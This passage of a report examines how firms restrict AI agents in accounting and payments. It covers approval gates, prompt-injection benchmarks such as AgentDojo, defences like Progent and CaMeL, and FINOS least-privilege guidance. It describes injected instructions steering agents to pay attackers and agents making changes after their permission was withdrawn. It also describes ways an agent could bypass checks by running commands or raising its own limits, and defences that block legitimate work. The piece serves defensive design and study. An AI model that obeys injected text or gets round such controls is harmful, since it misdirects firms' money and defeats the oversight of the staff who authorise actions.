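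Simpler mismatches have occurred in real products. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security advisories, all since fixed, from three agent products. In 12, the product did something the approval did not cover, even though nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, an approval remained valid after the facts behind it had changed, for example after a script was rewritten. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern a single product, so they don't show how common such faults are, but they suggest that a firm should first make sure its approvals cover the exact action.

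The paper also tests how agents behave when their authority changes during a task. Five models worked on 18 tasks that involved lasting changes to records, with instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. After the agent had started, the approval was withdrawn or a fact it depended on was altered. Some agents received no signal, some received a notice, and some had a tool for checking the current status. For runs where the service itself did not check authority, the table shows the number in which the agent completed the task with an unauthorised change.

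| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests. The figures without a signal make the agents look worse than they are, because in 22 of the 36 cases nothing the agent could read would have revealed the change. A careful agent could have noticed the change in the other 14, and GPT still completed eight of those without authority. The status tool helped GPT, which used it in 34 of 36 runs, much more than it helped models that seldom used it.

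When the service checked authority itself, it allowed no unauthorised changes. This result follows from the design, because the service and the experiment's scoring applied the same rule. The service also refused no legitimate changes in the runs where nothing had gone wrong, which is more informative. In 42 cases, agents could still finish properly after a refusal, for instance by obtaining up-to-date information. The number they did finish properly ranged from 9 for Qwen to 30 for GPT. A firm that adds such a check can therefore expect agents to leave some work for its staff to finish.

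Ordinary measures of success can miss an agent acting after its permission has been withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro adapted three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test of agents, and withdrew permission just before the agent changed a customer's record. Without a check, four of the five models made the change every time. The official scorer gave full marks because it evaluates only the final state of the database.

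Many firms keep approvals in one system and the ledger in another, so a single database transaction cannot cover both. In Santos-Grueiro's tests of this arrangement, a program that checked both systems just before writing still let through every change whose approval was withdrawn after the check. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a short-lived permission that the approval system issues for one exact change and the ledger uses up as it writes. Withdrawing an approval doesn't cancel a reservation already issued, so with a ten-second reservation, an approver who changes their mind after three seconds may be too late.

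The added time averages less than a millisecond in a process that takes about 50 milliseconds. Conflicts between agents cause more delay. When 16 programs tried to change the same record at once, one succeeded and the other 15 had to start again because the first change made their approvals out of date. If approvals depended on the version of a whole supplier file, 16 invoices from one supplier would block each other. Tying each approval to its own invoice avoids this.

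Santos-Grueiro proved the design's main safety properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The proofs assume that every change passes through the checking service and that the firm's policy lists every fact that matters. If the policy omits delivery records, an invoice for goods that never arrived still satisfies it.

### Stripe: restricted keys and approval rules

Several current products use parts of this pattern. According to Stripe's *API keys*, programs connect to its sandboxes and its live service with separate keys, and a key for one cannot reach records in the other. The PocketOS agent's token, by contrast, worked in both staging and production.

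In Stripe's live service, an ordinary secret key can do anything in the account, but a restricted key can do only what the firm selects. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* recommends restricted keys for AI agents and describes three settings for each type of record: none (the default), read and write. Like Xero's scopes, these settings don't limit amounts.

Stripe's approval rules can hold an agent's actions until a person signs off. A firm can tag a restricted key as belonging to an agent when it creates the key. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* lists the actions that then need a person's approval by default: refunds, payouts, outbound payments and transfers, currency conversions and subscription cancellations. If the agent tries to pay the $12,400 invoice from the firm's Stripe balance, Stripe returns an error and creates an approval request. A designated reviewer approves or denies it,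 and after approval Stripe completes the payment itself. Nobody can approve their own request. In a business with one employee, the agent's key counts as a separate party, so the owner can approve what the agent proposes.

Stripe's software enforces these limits, but the firm decides how strict they are. Without approval, the agent can do anything its key permits that no rule covers. Charging a customer does not need approval by default, although a firm can add a rule that requires it. According to Stripe's guide to keys, the default rules cover changes to account configuration, but the list in its approvals guide includes no such changes. A firm should therefore check the rules in its own account, especially for changes to bank details. Firms can also make a rule depend on the amount or on the number of requests in a given period. Limiting the number of requests helps against an agent that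 splits a large payment into small ones.

The default rules apply only to tagged keys, so they don't cover an agent that uses an untagged one. Stripe also lets a firm restrict a live key to its own servers' IP addresses, so a key that a coding agent finds on a developer's computer would fail if used from there. By default, only administrators can change the approval rules, and a firm can require a second person to approve those changes too.

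### SAP: parked journal entries

Many large companies keep their ledgers in SAP S/4HANA. In its verification process, a requester submits a journal entry and a processor reviews it. SAP's *Defining How to Hold and Verify General Journal Entries* explains that a submitted entry receives its final document number but remains "parked", so it does not change any account balance. The entry is posted when the processor approves it. If the processor rejects it, the requester has to edit and resubmit it.

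Parked entries can also cause errors. If a $12,400 expense for March is still parked when the firm closes the month, March's costs are $12,400 too low. SAP therefore makes it a month-end task to check that no submitted entries remain.

This design works as intended when an agent's account can only submit entries. The agent can prepare an entry unaided, but a person from a group the firm has chosen must approve it. SAP's software enforces this only if the firm sets the agent's authorisations correctly. SAP's *Journal Entry copied from Verify General Journal Entries app does not proceed* explains why a customer's copied entry posted without approval. The user had authority to post, so the app offered a "Post" button instead of "Submit". Another SAP app posts entries directly and cannot start the approval process, according to SAP's *How to initiate the workflow for journal entry verification?*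 An agent with posting rights could therefore bypass approval even if the process works for everyone else.

SAP acknowledges that the 2021, 2022 and 2023 versions of S/4HANA did not check whether an approver had authority to post entries. Anyone who received an approval task could post the entry by approving it, even without the right to post it directly. Firms using these versions have to control who receives these tasks.

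SAP now sells an agent that calculates month-end adjustments and gives an accountant a list of entries to review and confirm, according to SAP's *Accounting Accruals Agent*. If the accountant has authority to post, this may be a maker-checker process with only one person in it. Oracle's supplier accruals assistant does less on its own. Oracle's guide, *AI Agent*, describes how the assistant marks items for review and links the user to the page where they can act on them.

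### Anthropic: agents that prepare the month-end close

Software that prepares a close and hands it to a person for sign-off is spreading quickly. Fulmore's *Before You Let the Agents Run the Close* lists products from BlackLine, FloQast, Microsoft and Workday, and cites a KPMG survey in which active use of AI in finance rose from 30% in 2024 to 75% in March 2026.

Anthropic offers ready-made agent templates rather than an accounting system. Its *Agents for financial services* introduces ten, including one that prepares journal entries for the month-end close and one that reconciles the general ledger. The company says users review and approve the work before anyone acts on it. Its guide to the templates' code, *Claude for Financial Services* (2026), states that the agents do not post to a ledger or carry out transactions, and that a person must sign off everything they produce.

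In Anthropic's ledger template, *GL Reconciler*, the software enforces a division of work among several agents, because bank and custodian statements come from outsiders and may contain hidden instructions. The agent that reads the statements has no connection to the firm's systems and can return only short answers in a fixed format. A coordinating agent has read-only access to the ledger but never opens the statements. Another agent writes the final report and has no connection to the ledger. This separation makes it difficult for a hidden instruction to reach any tool that could do harm, although false figures could still pass through in the correct format.

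These agents can compare records, trace a discrepancy and write a report without human help. A controller then signs off the report. The template has no approval gate for corrections to the ledger, so the firm has to approve those outside it. The template also relies on the firm to make the ledger connection read-only.

Anthropic encourages firms to change the connections and widen or narrow what each agent does. If a firm replaces the read-only connection with one that can write, the statement that the agents do not post becomes only an instruction. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of instruction files for agents in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the software. A firm can check its own setup by sending a posting request to a test company, using a credential with the agent's exact permissions and without involving the model. If the entry posts, only the agent's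 instructions were stopping it from posting.

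## Permission rules tested on a simulated bank

Rules that stop an agent from paying an attacker can also stop it from paying a genuine bill. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that measures both effects. One part simulates a bank account, and researchers have since used it to compare ways of restricting agents.

### Sixteen tasks and nine attacks

The banking agent has 11 tools for jobs such as making transfers and summarising statements. The test includes 16 user tasks, such as paying a bill saved as a text file, and nine attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal gives 144 test cases. In each case, while doing the user's task, the agent reads text containing an instruction to pursue the attacker's goal.

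Such prompt injection can work because a language model receives both the user's request and the documents it reads as text, with no formal way to tell instructions from data. The agent cannot simply ignore the documents, because many tasks depend on them. *AutoDojo* (2026), a later test built on the same tasks, classes only four of the 16 banking tasks as fully specified by the user. In most of the others, the agent has to look up a detail such as the amount.

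A program scores each case by examining the agent's answer and the state of the account before and after. It reports how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes under attack, and how often it achieves the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge, because the injected text might fool it too. The attack score leaves out ordinary mistakes, so if the agent misreads a bill and pays the wrong amount, the test counts a failed task rather than a successful attack.

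The 2024 tests included a simple form of least privilege. Before reading any outside text, the model chose the tools it needed, and the software removed the rest. With GPT-4o, this cut the attack success rate to 7.5% across AgentDojo's four settings (banking, travel, workplace messaging and office work). The defence works well for summarising transactions, which doesn't require a transfer tool, but it doesn't help when the agent has to pay a bill, because the agent then needs the same tool as the attacker. In 17% of all test cases, the tools required for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack.

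### Progent: written rules for each tool call

Rules can be more precise if they also cover how the agent uses a tool. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a program between the agent and its tools that checks the name and arguments of every call. For the invoice agent, two such rules might be:

- **Standing rule:** forbid a payment if the supplier is not on the firm's list or the amount is over $20,000.
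- **Task rule:** allow a payment if the supplier is number 118 and the amount is $12,400.

If the agent requests a payment of $12,400 to supplier 118, the standing rule doesn't forbid it and the task rule allows it, so the payment goes ahead. The standing rule blocks a payment to an unlisted supplier. Progent also blocks a $9,000 payment to another listed supplier, because no rule allows it. After a refusal, Progent sends the agent the reason and a request to continue with the user's task.

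The wording of the standing rule matters because Progent applies standing rules before task rules, and a task rule cannot block a call that a standing rule explicitly allows. If the firm had written "allow payments of up to $20,000 to listed suppliers", the agent could have paid any of those suppliers even though its only task was to summarise invoices.

A language model writes the task rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Progent then uses an SMT solver, a program that can settle logical questions of this kind, to compare the old and new rules. If A(P) is the set of calls that the rules P allow, Progent accepts new rules P′ automatically only when

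A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A rule change needs approval if the new rules allow anything that the old ones blocked. Suppose a task rule allows payments of up to $12,400 to supplier 118. Lowering the limit to $12,000 allows nothing new. Replacing supplier 118 with supplier 240 needs approval because the old rules blocked payments to supplier 240, even though the agent can still pay only one supplier.

### CaMeL: a planner that never reads the invoice

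CaMeL, a design from 2025, separates the model that plans the work from the model that reads untrusted text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the latest invoice from supplier 118:

1. The planning model sees the request and descriptions of the tools, but not the invoice. It writes a short program to fetch the invoice, find the amount and pay the supplier.
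2. CaMeL's software runs the program and keeps the invoice where the planning model cannot see it.
3. A separate model with no tools reads the invoice and returns the amount.
4. The software records that the amount came from the invoice, and checks the firm's policies before it calls the payment tool.

An instruction hidden in the invoice cannot add a second payment, because CaMeL writes the program before it fetches the document. But the invoice can still affect the values the program uses, so a false account number could send the planned payment to the wrong account. CaMeL therefore also needs policies about data. A firm might require the account number to come from its own supplier records rather than from an invoice. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes tracking where data comes from as a way to block payments or messages to a recipient that an attacker has altered.

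Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that protecting each agent separately does not necessarily protect a group of agents that pass work to one another. They propose sending trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In their test, this reduced attack success to zero, from 12.9% for the same system without CaMeL. A firm that divides a month-end close among several agents would need similar protection for the messages between them.

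### What the defences stopped, and the work they lost

In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) ran both systems and their own defence, also called KAIROS, on all 144 banking cases. The agent in the results below used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.1% | 83.3% |
| Repeating the user's request | 36.8% | 86.1% |
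| Marking untrusted text | 45.1% | 79.2% |
| Software that detects injected text | 3.5% | 30.6% |
| Progent | 9.7% | 72.2% |
| CaMeL, with its policies on | 0.0% | 36.1% |
| KAIROS | 0.0% | 82.6% |

The two percentages for the undefended agent add up to more than 100%, so it must have completed both the user's task and the attacker's in at least 38 of the 144 cases. A user who checked only that the bill had been paid would not have noticed the attack.

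Progent reduced successful attacks from 62 to 14, while completed tasks fell from 120 to 104. CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 52 tasks. CaMeL may still be the better choice where payments are large and staff can finish the remaining work. For an agent that handles hundreds of small invoices a day, losing more than half of its output would remove most of the reason for using it.

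Shi and colleagues reported that Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% across the four settings, while Hempel and colleagues reported a smaller drop, from 47.0% to 11.5%. The agents used different models, and each team was comparing its own system with others, so the effect in a given firm could easily lie outside this range.

CaMeL's low completion rate seems to come mainly from its policies rather than from separating planning from reading. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 banking runs (37.5%) with policy checks on, and roughly twice as many with them off. The result was the same for both models tested. Hempel and colleagues also got 36% to 38% with three quite different models. A more capable model therefore may not help much if the policies forbid steps that a task requires. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL in all four of its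 settings. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 tasks when it was not under attack. The team that ran this test had also built a competing system.

KAIROS avoids some of this loss by holding actions that its rules cannot establish are safe. The agent can continue working, and a second model or a person decides on the held action later. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85.1% of tasks across the four settings. When the researchers made KAIROS refuse every uncertain action instead, the completion rate fell to 42.7%, with no measurable improvement in security.

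Holding an action can keep the agent from finishing a task when later steps depend on that action. Under attack, the agent completed 37.1% of a different set of more open-ended tasks with KAIROS, compared with 55.5% without it. An invoice agent might be less affected, because it can usually prepare the next invoice while a payment waits.

Fixed attack texts can also make a defence look stronger than it is, so AutoDojo uses software to revise the text when attacks fail. Hempel and colleagues reprint AutoDojo results in which 7.7% of these attacks succeeded against an agent protected by Progent and 52.4% against an undefended one. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and now very old model, so the comparison between defences is more useful than the percentages.

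### What newer models change

Some 2026 models resist AgentDojo's standard attack on their own. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 20 banking cases each, and neither carried out the attacker's goal. Kodathala then added a rule that allowed payments only to known payees, much like the standing rule for the invoice agent. When there was no attack, task completion fell from 100% to 80% for both models because the rule blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee. The drop was large because the sample was tiny, but any firm with new suppliers would face the same problem.

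The list still had some value as part of a set of rules that blocked seven calls serving the attacker's goals, including two password changes. But Fable 5 completed none of the users' tasks under attack, with or without the rules, and Gemini's completion rate fell from 60% to 40% when the rules were on.

Resistance also varies between models. In a separate set of eight attack scenarios, Kodathala ran each model five times per scenario and counted it as resistant to a scenario only if it never attempted the harmful action. Fable 5 resisted all eight, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each resisted four, and Gemini 3.5 Flash resisted three. A firm that switches models could lose much of its protection unless it enforces its rules outside the model.

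Yin (2026), in *The Same Zero*, tested such rules on the full set of banking cases. One control refused sensitive actions without a recorded confirmation, and another checked each call's arguments. Together they cut the attack success rate from 4.3% to 0.5%, but task completion also fell by 6.9 percentage points to 79.7%. In a smaller test, Yin combined warnings in the prompt with a keyword filter. No attacks succeeded, but the agent failed all 20 legitimate tasks. Attack success alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a defence, because attacks also fail against an agent that does nothing.

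Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, similarly found that instructing agents to seek approval did not reliably stop dangerous actions. Checks outside the model stopped most of these actions but also blocked some legitimate work.

In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested mandatory access control, in which a central policy decides what each part of a system may do. Their system, SEAgent, labels agents, tools and databases, and tracks how information moves between them. It can allow an action, block it or ask the user. No attacks succeeded in their tests, which included AgentDojo, and SEAgent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. But the researchers measured task completion on benchmarks other than AgentDojo, so the results do not show how many banking tasks an agent could still complete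 under the restrictions.

### Wrong payments that the rules allow

Like scopes and amount limits, the two example rules would allow a payment for goods that never arrived. If a model drafts the task rule from a misread invoice, the rule will permit the wrong amount. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs.

Attackers can exploit this by planting false information instead of instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested such attacks in AgentDojo. With its normal policies, CaMeL let 23.1% succeed, while the other defences let through 22.2% to 50.0%. Stricter policies reduced CaMeL's rate to zero, but the paper warns that writing a complete set is much harder in practice. A policy could require an invoice's amount to match a purchase order that the supplier cannot edit,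 but this would help little if the purchase order were also wrong.

Permitted actions can also cause harm when combined. Suppose an agent may read payroll records to reconcile the accounts and may email suppliers about their invoices. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let the agent email employees' salary details to a supplier. A rule that checks only the recipient's address would allow the email. CaMeL and SEAgent could block it by tracking where the information came from, provided the firm had marked payroll data as confidential and banned sending it outside the firm.

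Tracking data would not catch every harmful sequence. An agent could pay a deposit and later pay the full invoice without subtracting the deposit, using only trusted records and approved suppliers. Kodathala accepts that a series of calls that are each permitted can produce an unwanted result. Hempel and colleagues add that no existing benchmark includes an attack made entirely of steps that are legitimate on their own. The low attack rates reported for these defences therefore provide almost no evidence about this kind of failure.

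### Who writes the rules

A person who writes rules by hand can overlook a dangerous action or block a necessary one. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) calls this process error-prone and notes that Progent's guarantees depend on the rules being complete and correct. Writing separate rules for every task would also take too long for an assistant that receives hundreds of different requests.

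Models can do much of the drafting of permission rules. In Shi and colleagues' tests, rules that a model wrote from the user's request alone cut attack success to 2.5%. An attacker could not influence those rules because the model had not yet seen any outside text. Letting the model revise the rules during the task lowered attack success further, to 1.0%, even though the researchers accepted every proposed change automatically. Only 6% of the changes would have given the agent more permissions, so a person reviewing only those would have had relatively little to do.

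These revisions carry more risk than the original rules because the model may base them on text from an attacker. Progent's solver can detect that a change would permit a new payment, but it cannot determine whether the payment is legitimate or whether the original rules were too permissive. If the original rules allow payments of up to $1 million to anyone, lowering the limit to $900,000 counts as a safe change.

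The attack success rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the original rules and every request for more permissions. But the researchers assumed the reviewer was security-conscious and would refuse to add an attacker's account to the list of recipients. Citigroup's approvers and the testers in Anthropic's permission study were less dependable.

A firm can rely less on both the model and the reviewer by writing the most important prohibitions itself. In Progent, rules that a model drafts for a task cannot override a standing prohibition. The firm's finance staff could set the supplier list and payment limit, and let the model decide which of the remaining actions each task needs. The agent should not have permission to edit the list.

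Before using the rules on live payments, the firm can run them against past invoices to see what they would have blocked. If 30 of last month's 1,000 invoices came from new suppliers, the standing rule would have stopped all 30. At ten minutes each, checking those suppliers and adding them to the list would take five hours a month. Replaying old invoices won't show how the agent responds to a refusal, so the firm also needs to run the agent in a test company.

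## The FINOS framework: least privilege specified for banks' agents

A permission rule only helps if the firm has decided correctly what to permit. The Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS), the financial services arm of the Linux Foundation, publishes guidance on that decision. The current version of its *AI Governance Framework*, the third, dated 26 October 2026, lists numbered risks from generative AI in finance and mitigations for them. Mitigation MI-18, set out in the *Agent Authority Least Privilege Framework*, covers what an agent may do.

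FINOS (2024) released the first draft of the framework in October 2024, and people from banks and technology companies write it together. The five maintainers listed in *New Project Announcement* (Eberhardt, 2025) came from Morgan Stanley, Citi, NatWest and the technology firms Scott Logic and ControlPlane. Vendors also contribute. Tetrate, which sells AI infrastructure, contributed six new pairs of risks and mitigations for agents, according to a press release that FINOS (2025) carried in October. Version 2.0, which FINOS (2025) announced the following month, added a section on agents.

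Banks share this work partly to save effort. *AI and Open Source in Financial Services* (Carter and Ellison, 2026) argues that firms gain no competitive advantage by developing AI compliance frameworks separately, because they use similar software and face the same regulators.

Banks can adopt all, part or none of the framework, since FINOS is not a regulator. In its *Response to Consultation*, FINOS asked the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, to recognise open libraries of controls as a legitimate way to carry out the Board's recommended AI practices, citing MI-18 as an example. Those practices are nonbinding (Freas, Werry and Simon, 2026, *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*), so recognition would raise the framework's standing without making it compulsory.

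### Roles, limits and expiry

MI-18 starts with the agent's job. In FINOS' examples, a customer service agent can read account information but cannot change it or transfer money. A risk assessment agent can analyse a customer's finances but cannot act on the resulting decision, and a trading agent works within position limits. The example closest to the invoice agent is a document-processing agent, which can analyse and store documents but makes no decisions. This role is slightly too narrow for the invoice agent, which also has to create drafts.

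FINOS asks firms to record which systems and data each type of agent can use, with a business reason for each permission and a history of changes. If a wrong entry from March turns up in June, an auditor can see what the agent had permission to do when the entry was made.

An agent's access rights can also depend on circumstances. A firm can block the agent from transactions above a set amount, restrict it further when it handles wealthy customers or those who have asked for extra privacy, and close some systems to it at night. These conditions rely on accurate records. If nobody has flagged a customer as sensitive, the agent gets its ordinary access.

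MI-24, a companion FINOS mitigation on approval gates, describes a timing problem with limits on totals. Suppose an agent has used $90,000 of a $100,000 daily limit and requests two payments of $9,000 at almost the same time. If the software checks both requests before recording either, each seems to bring the total to $99,000, so it approves both and the total reaches $108,000. The software should reserve the first $9,000 before it checks the second request.

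Under MI-18, access should end when the task does or after a fixed time. An agent that temporarily needs extra rights must get a person's approval, and those rights then expire automatically. FINOS's *Agentic System Credential Protection Framework* adds a credential broker, a service that issues short-lived credentials for a specific task and stores long-lived ones where the agent cannot read them. If PocketOS had worked this way, its agent would not have found a long-lived token in a file.

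MI-18 also enforces separation of duties through privileges, so that no single agent can complete a high-risk process from start to finish. Some business software enforces this only on the screen, by hiding the "Post" button from some users. But agents call a system's API directly, as FINOS's *Agent Action Authorization Bypass* points out, so a hidden button doesn't stop them. If the agent's credential lacks the right to post, the accounting system can refuse the request however it arrives.

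### Tool manager, gateway and operating system

The tool manager turns the agent's requests into API calls. For the $12,400 invoice, it checks that the request comes from the invoice agent, that this role may create drafts, and that the supplier and amount are within the agent's limits. Under the FINOS framework, it should reject any other request and log the attempt under the agent's identity.

The call then reaches the API gateway, a server through which a firm routes calls to its systems. The gateway can limit how many requests each type of agent makes and check for unusual patterns. If the invoice agent normally creates 50 drafts a day, the gateway could stop it at 200, even if each draft is acceptable on its own.

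Both checks depend on the agent acting only through the tools it has been given. An agent that can run commands can get around the checks, for example by starting a program that takes a database password from a configuration file and connects straight to the ledger. The tool manager would receive, at most, a request to run a command, and the connection would bypass the gateway. The firm can close some of these routes by blocking every network connection except the one to the gateway, but the agent could still damage files on the computer where it runs.

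FINOS therefore adds another enforcement point beneath the agent, in the operating system. The agent can start programs only through an execution broker, a small program that starts only what is on an approved list. The operating system enforces the same list independently, so a fault in the broker does not let the agent run unapproved programs. If the operating system's check is unavailable, the agent cannot run any programs.

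Each entry in the approved list has to give the program's exact location and the arguments it accepts. The broker has to check which folder a command names, because `rm -rf ./build` deletes one folder, while `rm -rf /` has the same form but tries to delete everything on the computer. FINOS also keeps interpreters such as Python off the list, because they run whatever code they receive. The list doesn't control what the agent can disclose, so the firm also has to restrict outgoing data.

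FINOS recommends keeping refusals short. An agent that keeps retrying is in effect searching the rules for a gap, and detailed explanations help it find one. Progent, by contrast, returns the reason for a blocked call to the agent, which can help the agent finish a legitimate task. A firm could reasonably explain a missing tax code in full but give no details when it blocks a payment to an unknown account.

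FINOS calls a policy that exists only in the agent's prompt "guidance, not enforcement", because the model can ignore it, as Lemkin found on Replit. FINOS counts a tool's checks as enforcement only if the agent cannot alter, restart or bypass them. For example, an agent that can edit the tool manager's settings could raise its own limit from $20,000 to $2 million.

### Sandboxed jobs that produce proposals

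Some finance work needs a general-purpose programming language. At month-end, for example, an agent might write a Python program to spread the cost of 40 annual contracts over the months they cover. FINOS recommends running such code as a sandboxed job, with a time limit, no credentials, no network access by default and a fixed copy of the data. Nobody has to approve each command, because the job cannot reach a live system.

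The job should produce "a proposal, not an effect", in this case a file of 40 draft entries. An ordinary program checks the file's size and format, and could also check that debits equal credits and that every account exists. A person then reviews the entries, and a separate service posts them.

If the agent's program spreads a $12,000 contract over ten months instead of twelve, the proposal shows a monthly cost of $1,200 instead of $1,000. The reviewer can correct the error before it reaches the ledger.

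The rule also works for software changes, where the proposal is a diff, a list of the lines the job would change. The rule protects the firm only if someone can realistically check the proposal. Few reviewers could properly examine a 4,000-line diff, so the firm should ask for smaller changes.

### A privilege table for the invoice agent

FINOS recommends that firms write down each agent's privileges but doesn't provide a table for an invoice agent. The table below is an illustration for a firm that receives about 1,000 supplier invoices a month. Its amounts, job titles and time limits are examples, not FINOS's recommendations. Where the agent has no rights, the last two columns apply to the employee or other program that takes the action.

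| Action | Test rights | Production rights | Approver | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Invented invoices | Supplier mailbox only | None | Credential lasts 1 hour |
| Draft entry | Any amount | Up to $20,000, listed suppliers only | None | Credential lasts 1 hour |
| Post entry | Yes | None, but can submit drafts | Accounts clerk | One posting, within 24 hours |
| Change supplier bank details | None | None | Two employees | One change, same day |
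| Release payment | None | None | Payments manager who did not approve the posting | One payment, within 24 hours |
| Change approval limits | None | None | Two senior managers | Increases end after 30 days |
| Deploy code | None | None | Reviewer who did not write the code | One version, within 24 hours |

Invented invoices let the firm test the agent, including its response to hidden instructions, without exposing real bank details. In production the agent needs real invoices but has no reason to open payroll files or other mailboxes. Requiring approval for every reading and draft would add 2,000 requests a month and leave staff less attention for postings. The one-hour credential suits an agent that works in short batches, and a copy left in a log would soon expire.

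**Drafting.** The test agent can draft any amount because the firm needs to know how it handles large and unusual invoices. In production, an employee enters invoices above $20,000 or from unlisted suppliers, working from the original document so that the largest invoices are read independently of the agent's figures. Drafts need no approver because they don't affect the accounts, and the agent can create them with the same one-hour credential it uses for reading.

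If the agent can post freely in a test company, the firm can run several month-ends in a row and see whether errors build up, as they did in AccountingBench, without asking staff to approve hundreds of test invoices. The firm should then repeat the trial with the permissions the agent will have in production, in case the process depends on the agent posting its own work. In production, a clerk approves each posting, because the agent should not check its own work and the clerk can consult delivery records. Each approval can be used once and expires after 24 hours, so the agent can't rely on an outdated one.

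**Bank details.** The agent never needs to change a supplier's bank account to process an invoice, so it has no right to do so in either environment. A test in the test company should show that a hidden instruction to make the change fails. When a supplier changes banks, one employee can call a number already on file and another can approve the change. The approval lasts only for the day because the call does not confirm any account number supplied later. Email is a poor basis for such a change, and Scott Logic does not accept new bank details by email, according to the footer of Eberhardt's message announcing the framework.

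A separate payment service sends the money, and the firm can test that service without giving the agent any payment rights. The payments manager must not be the person who approved the posting, or one employee could get a false invoice paid. If a payment isn't due for a month, the manager should approve it shortly before the due date so that the 24-hour limit isn't a problem.

An agent should not be able to raise its own limits, because they would then not constrain it, and a trial does not require that ability. Two senior managers must agree to any change, so that neither can loosen a control alone for convenience. Increases expire after 30 days unless the managers renew them, because temporary increases are easy to forget, as happened at Citigroup's London brokerage. Reductions should stay in force until someone changes them.

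**Code.** The invoice agent doesn't write software, so it doesn't need permission to deploy it, even in the test environment. A coding agent should have its own table and credential. A reviewer who did not write the change is more likely to notice a mistaken assumption in it. The approval covers one version, so any later edit needs another review. The 24-hour limit reduces the chance that other changes have made the test results outdated.

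A user can undo a carefully written table by clicking "always allow" in the agent's software. FINOS accepts approvals given in advance, within limits. Approving a narrow tool that creates draft invoices in advance is reasonably safe, but doing the same for a tool that runs commands covers anything the agent's credentials can reach. People also cannot approve in advance what they could not approve at the time, so a clerk with a $5,000 limit cannot pre-approve a $12,400 posting.

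Advance approvals should also name an environment and an expiry date, so that one given for the test company does not work on the live ledger. If the software stores these approvals with a project's code, everyone who copies the project and any automatic jobs that run from it will inherit them.

### What the controls cost

FINOS acknowledges that MI-18 is complex, may slow systems down, takes significant integration work and can make agents less useful if the rules are too strict. It doesn't estimate the size of any of these drawbacks.

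The number of rights to specify grows quickly. The table has seven actions and two environments, so the firm has to decide on 14 sets of rights for one agent and 140 for ten. If the rights also varied across three ranges of amounts and two types of customer, the ten agents would need 840 sets, each with a written reason and a regular review. Few firms could keep so many accurate. A firm would do better to start with a few roles and simple limits, and add conditions only where a mistake would be expensive.

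How much usefulness an agent loses depends on how much of its work falls outside the rules. On the simulated bank, some agents lost more than half of their tasks under strict policies. In the illustration, if 80 of the 1,000 invoices are too large or come from unlisted suppliers, and each takes an employee six minutes to enter, the restrictions add eight hours of work a month. Most firms would probably accept that. If 500 invoices fell outside the rules, the extra work would take 50 hours, and the firm would need to raise the limit or add suppliers to its list.

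Integration can be harder because existing products don't always support the limits a firm wants. Xero's scopes don't restrict amounts, so the firm would have to enforce the $20,000 limit in its own tool manager. An agent that reached Xero by another route would avoid the limit. An older ledger that staff and programs access with one shared password is worse, because it can't distinguish the agent from a clerk.

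The operating-system layer probably takes the most work to maintain, because the firm has to recheck its list of approved programs whenever one of them changes. The firm can avoid most of this work for an invoice agent if the agent can't run commands, and can then concentrate on coding agents, which usually need to run them.

FINOS reports no tests of MI-18, so the evidence for it comes from incidents such as PocketOS and from experiments with similar rules. MI-18 also leaves many thresholds to the firm, so two banks could both claim to follow it but set very different limits. FINOS is drafting more precise requirements for some related controls. One would forbid exposing credentials in an agent's memory, prompts, logs or working files, and an auditor could check whether a firm complies.

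### Can one agent approve another's work?

The FINOS framework lets agents check each other's work, but an agent's check can be the last one only for actions the firm hasn't reserved for a person. For high-risk operations, FINOS recommends in mitigation MI-18 that agents of different types take part in the approval process, with human approval above a level of risk that the firm sets. The stricter MI-24 requires a person to decide on any action the firm has designated as needing approval, and rules out the agent as an approver. FINOS doesn't specify whether posting a $12,400 invoice should be reserved for a person.

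Agents have advantages as checkers. They can examine every invoice without getting tired, and Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked far more of the planted dangerous commands than its human testers refused.

The main objection is that agents built on the same model may make the same mistakes. Suppose one agent misreads 10 of 1,000 invoices and a second agent checks its work. If the checker misses one error in ten and its mistakes are unrelated to the first agent's, about one wrong invoice gets through. If the checker instead misreads five of those 10 invoices in the same way, it misses all five, plus one in ten of the rest, so an average of 5.5 wrong invoices get through. The true overlap depends on the models and the documents, so a firm would have to measure it on its own invoices.

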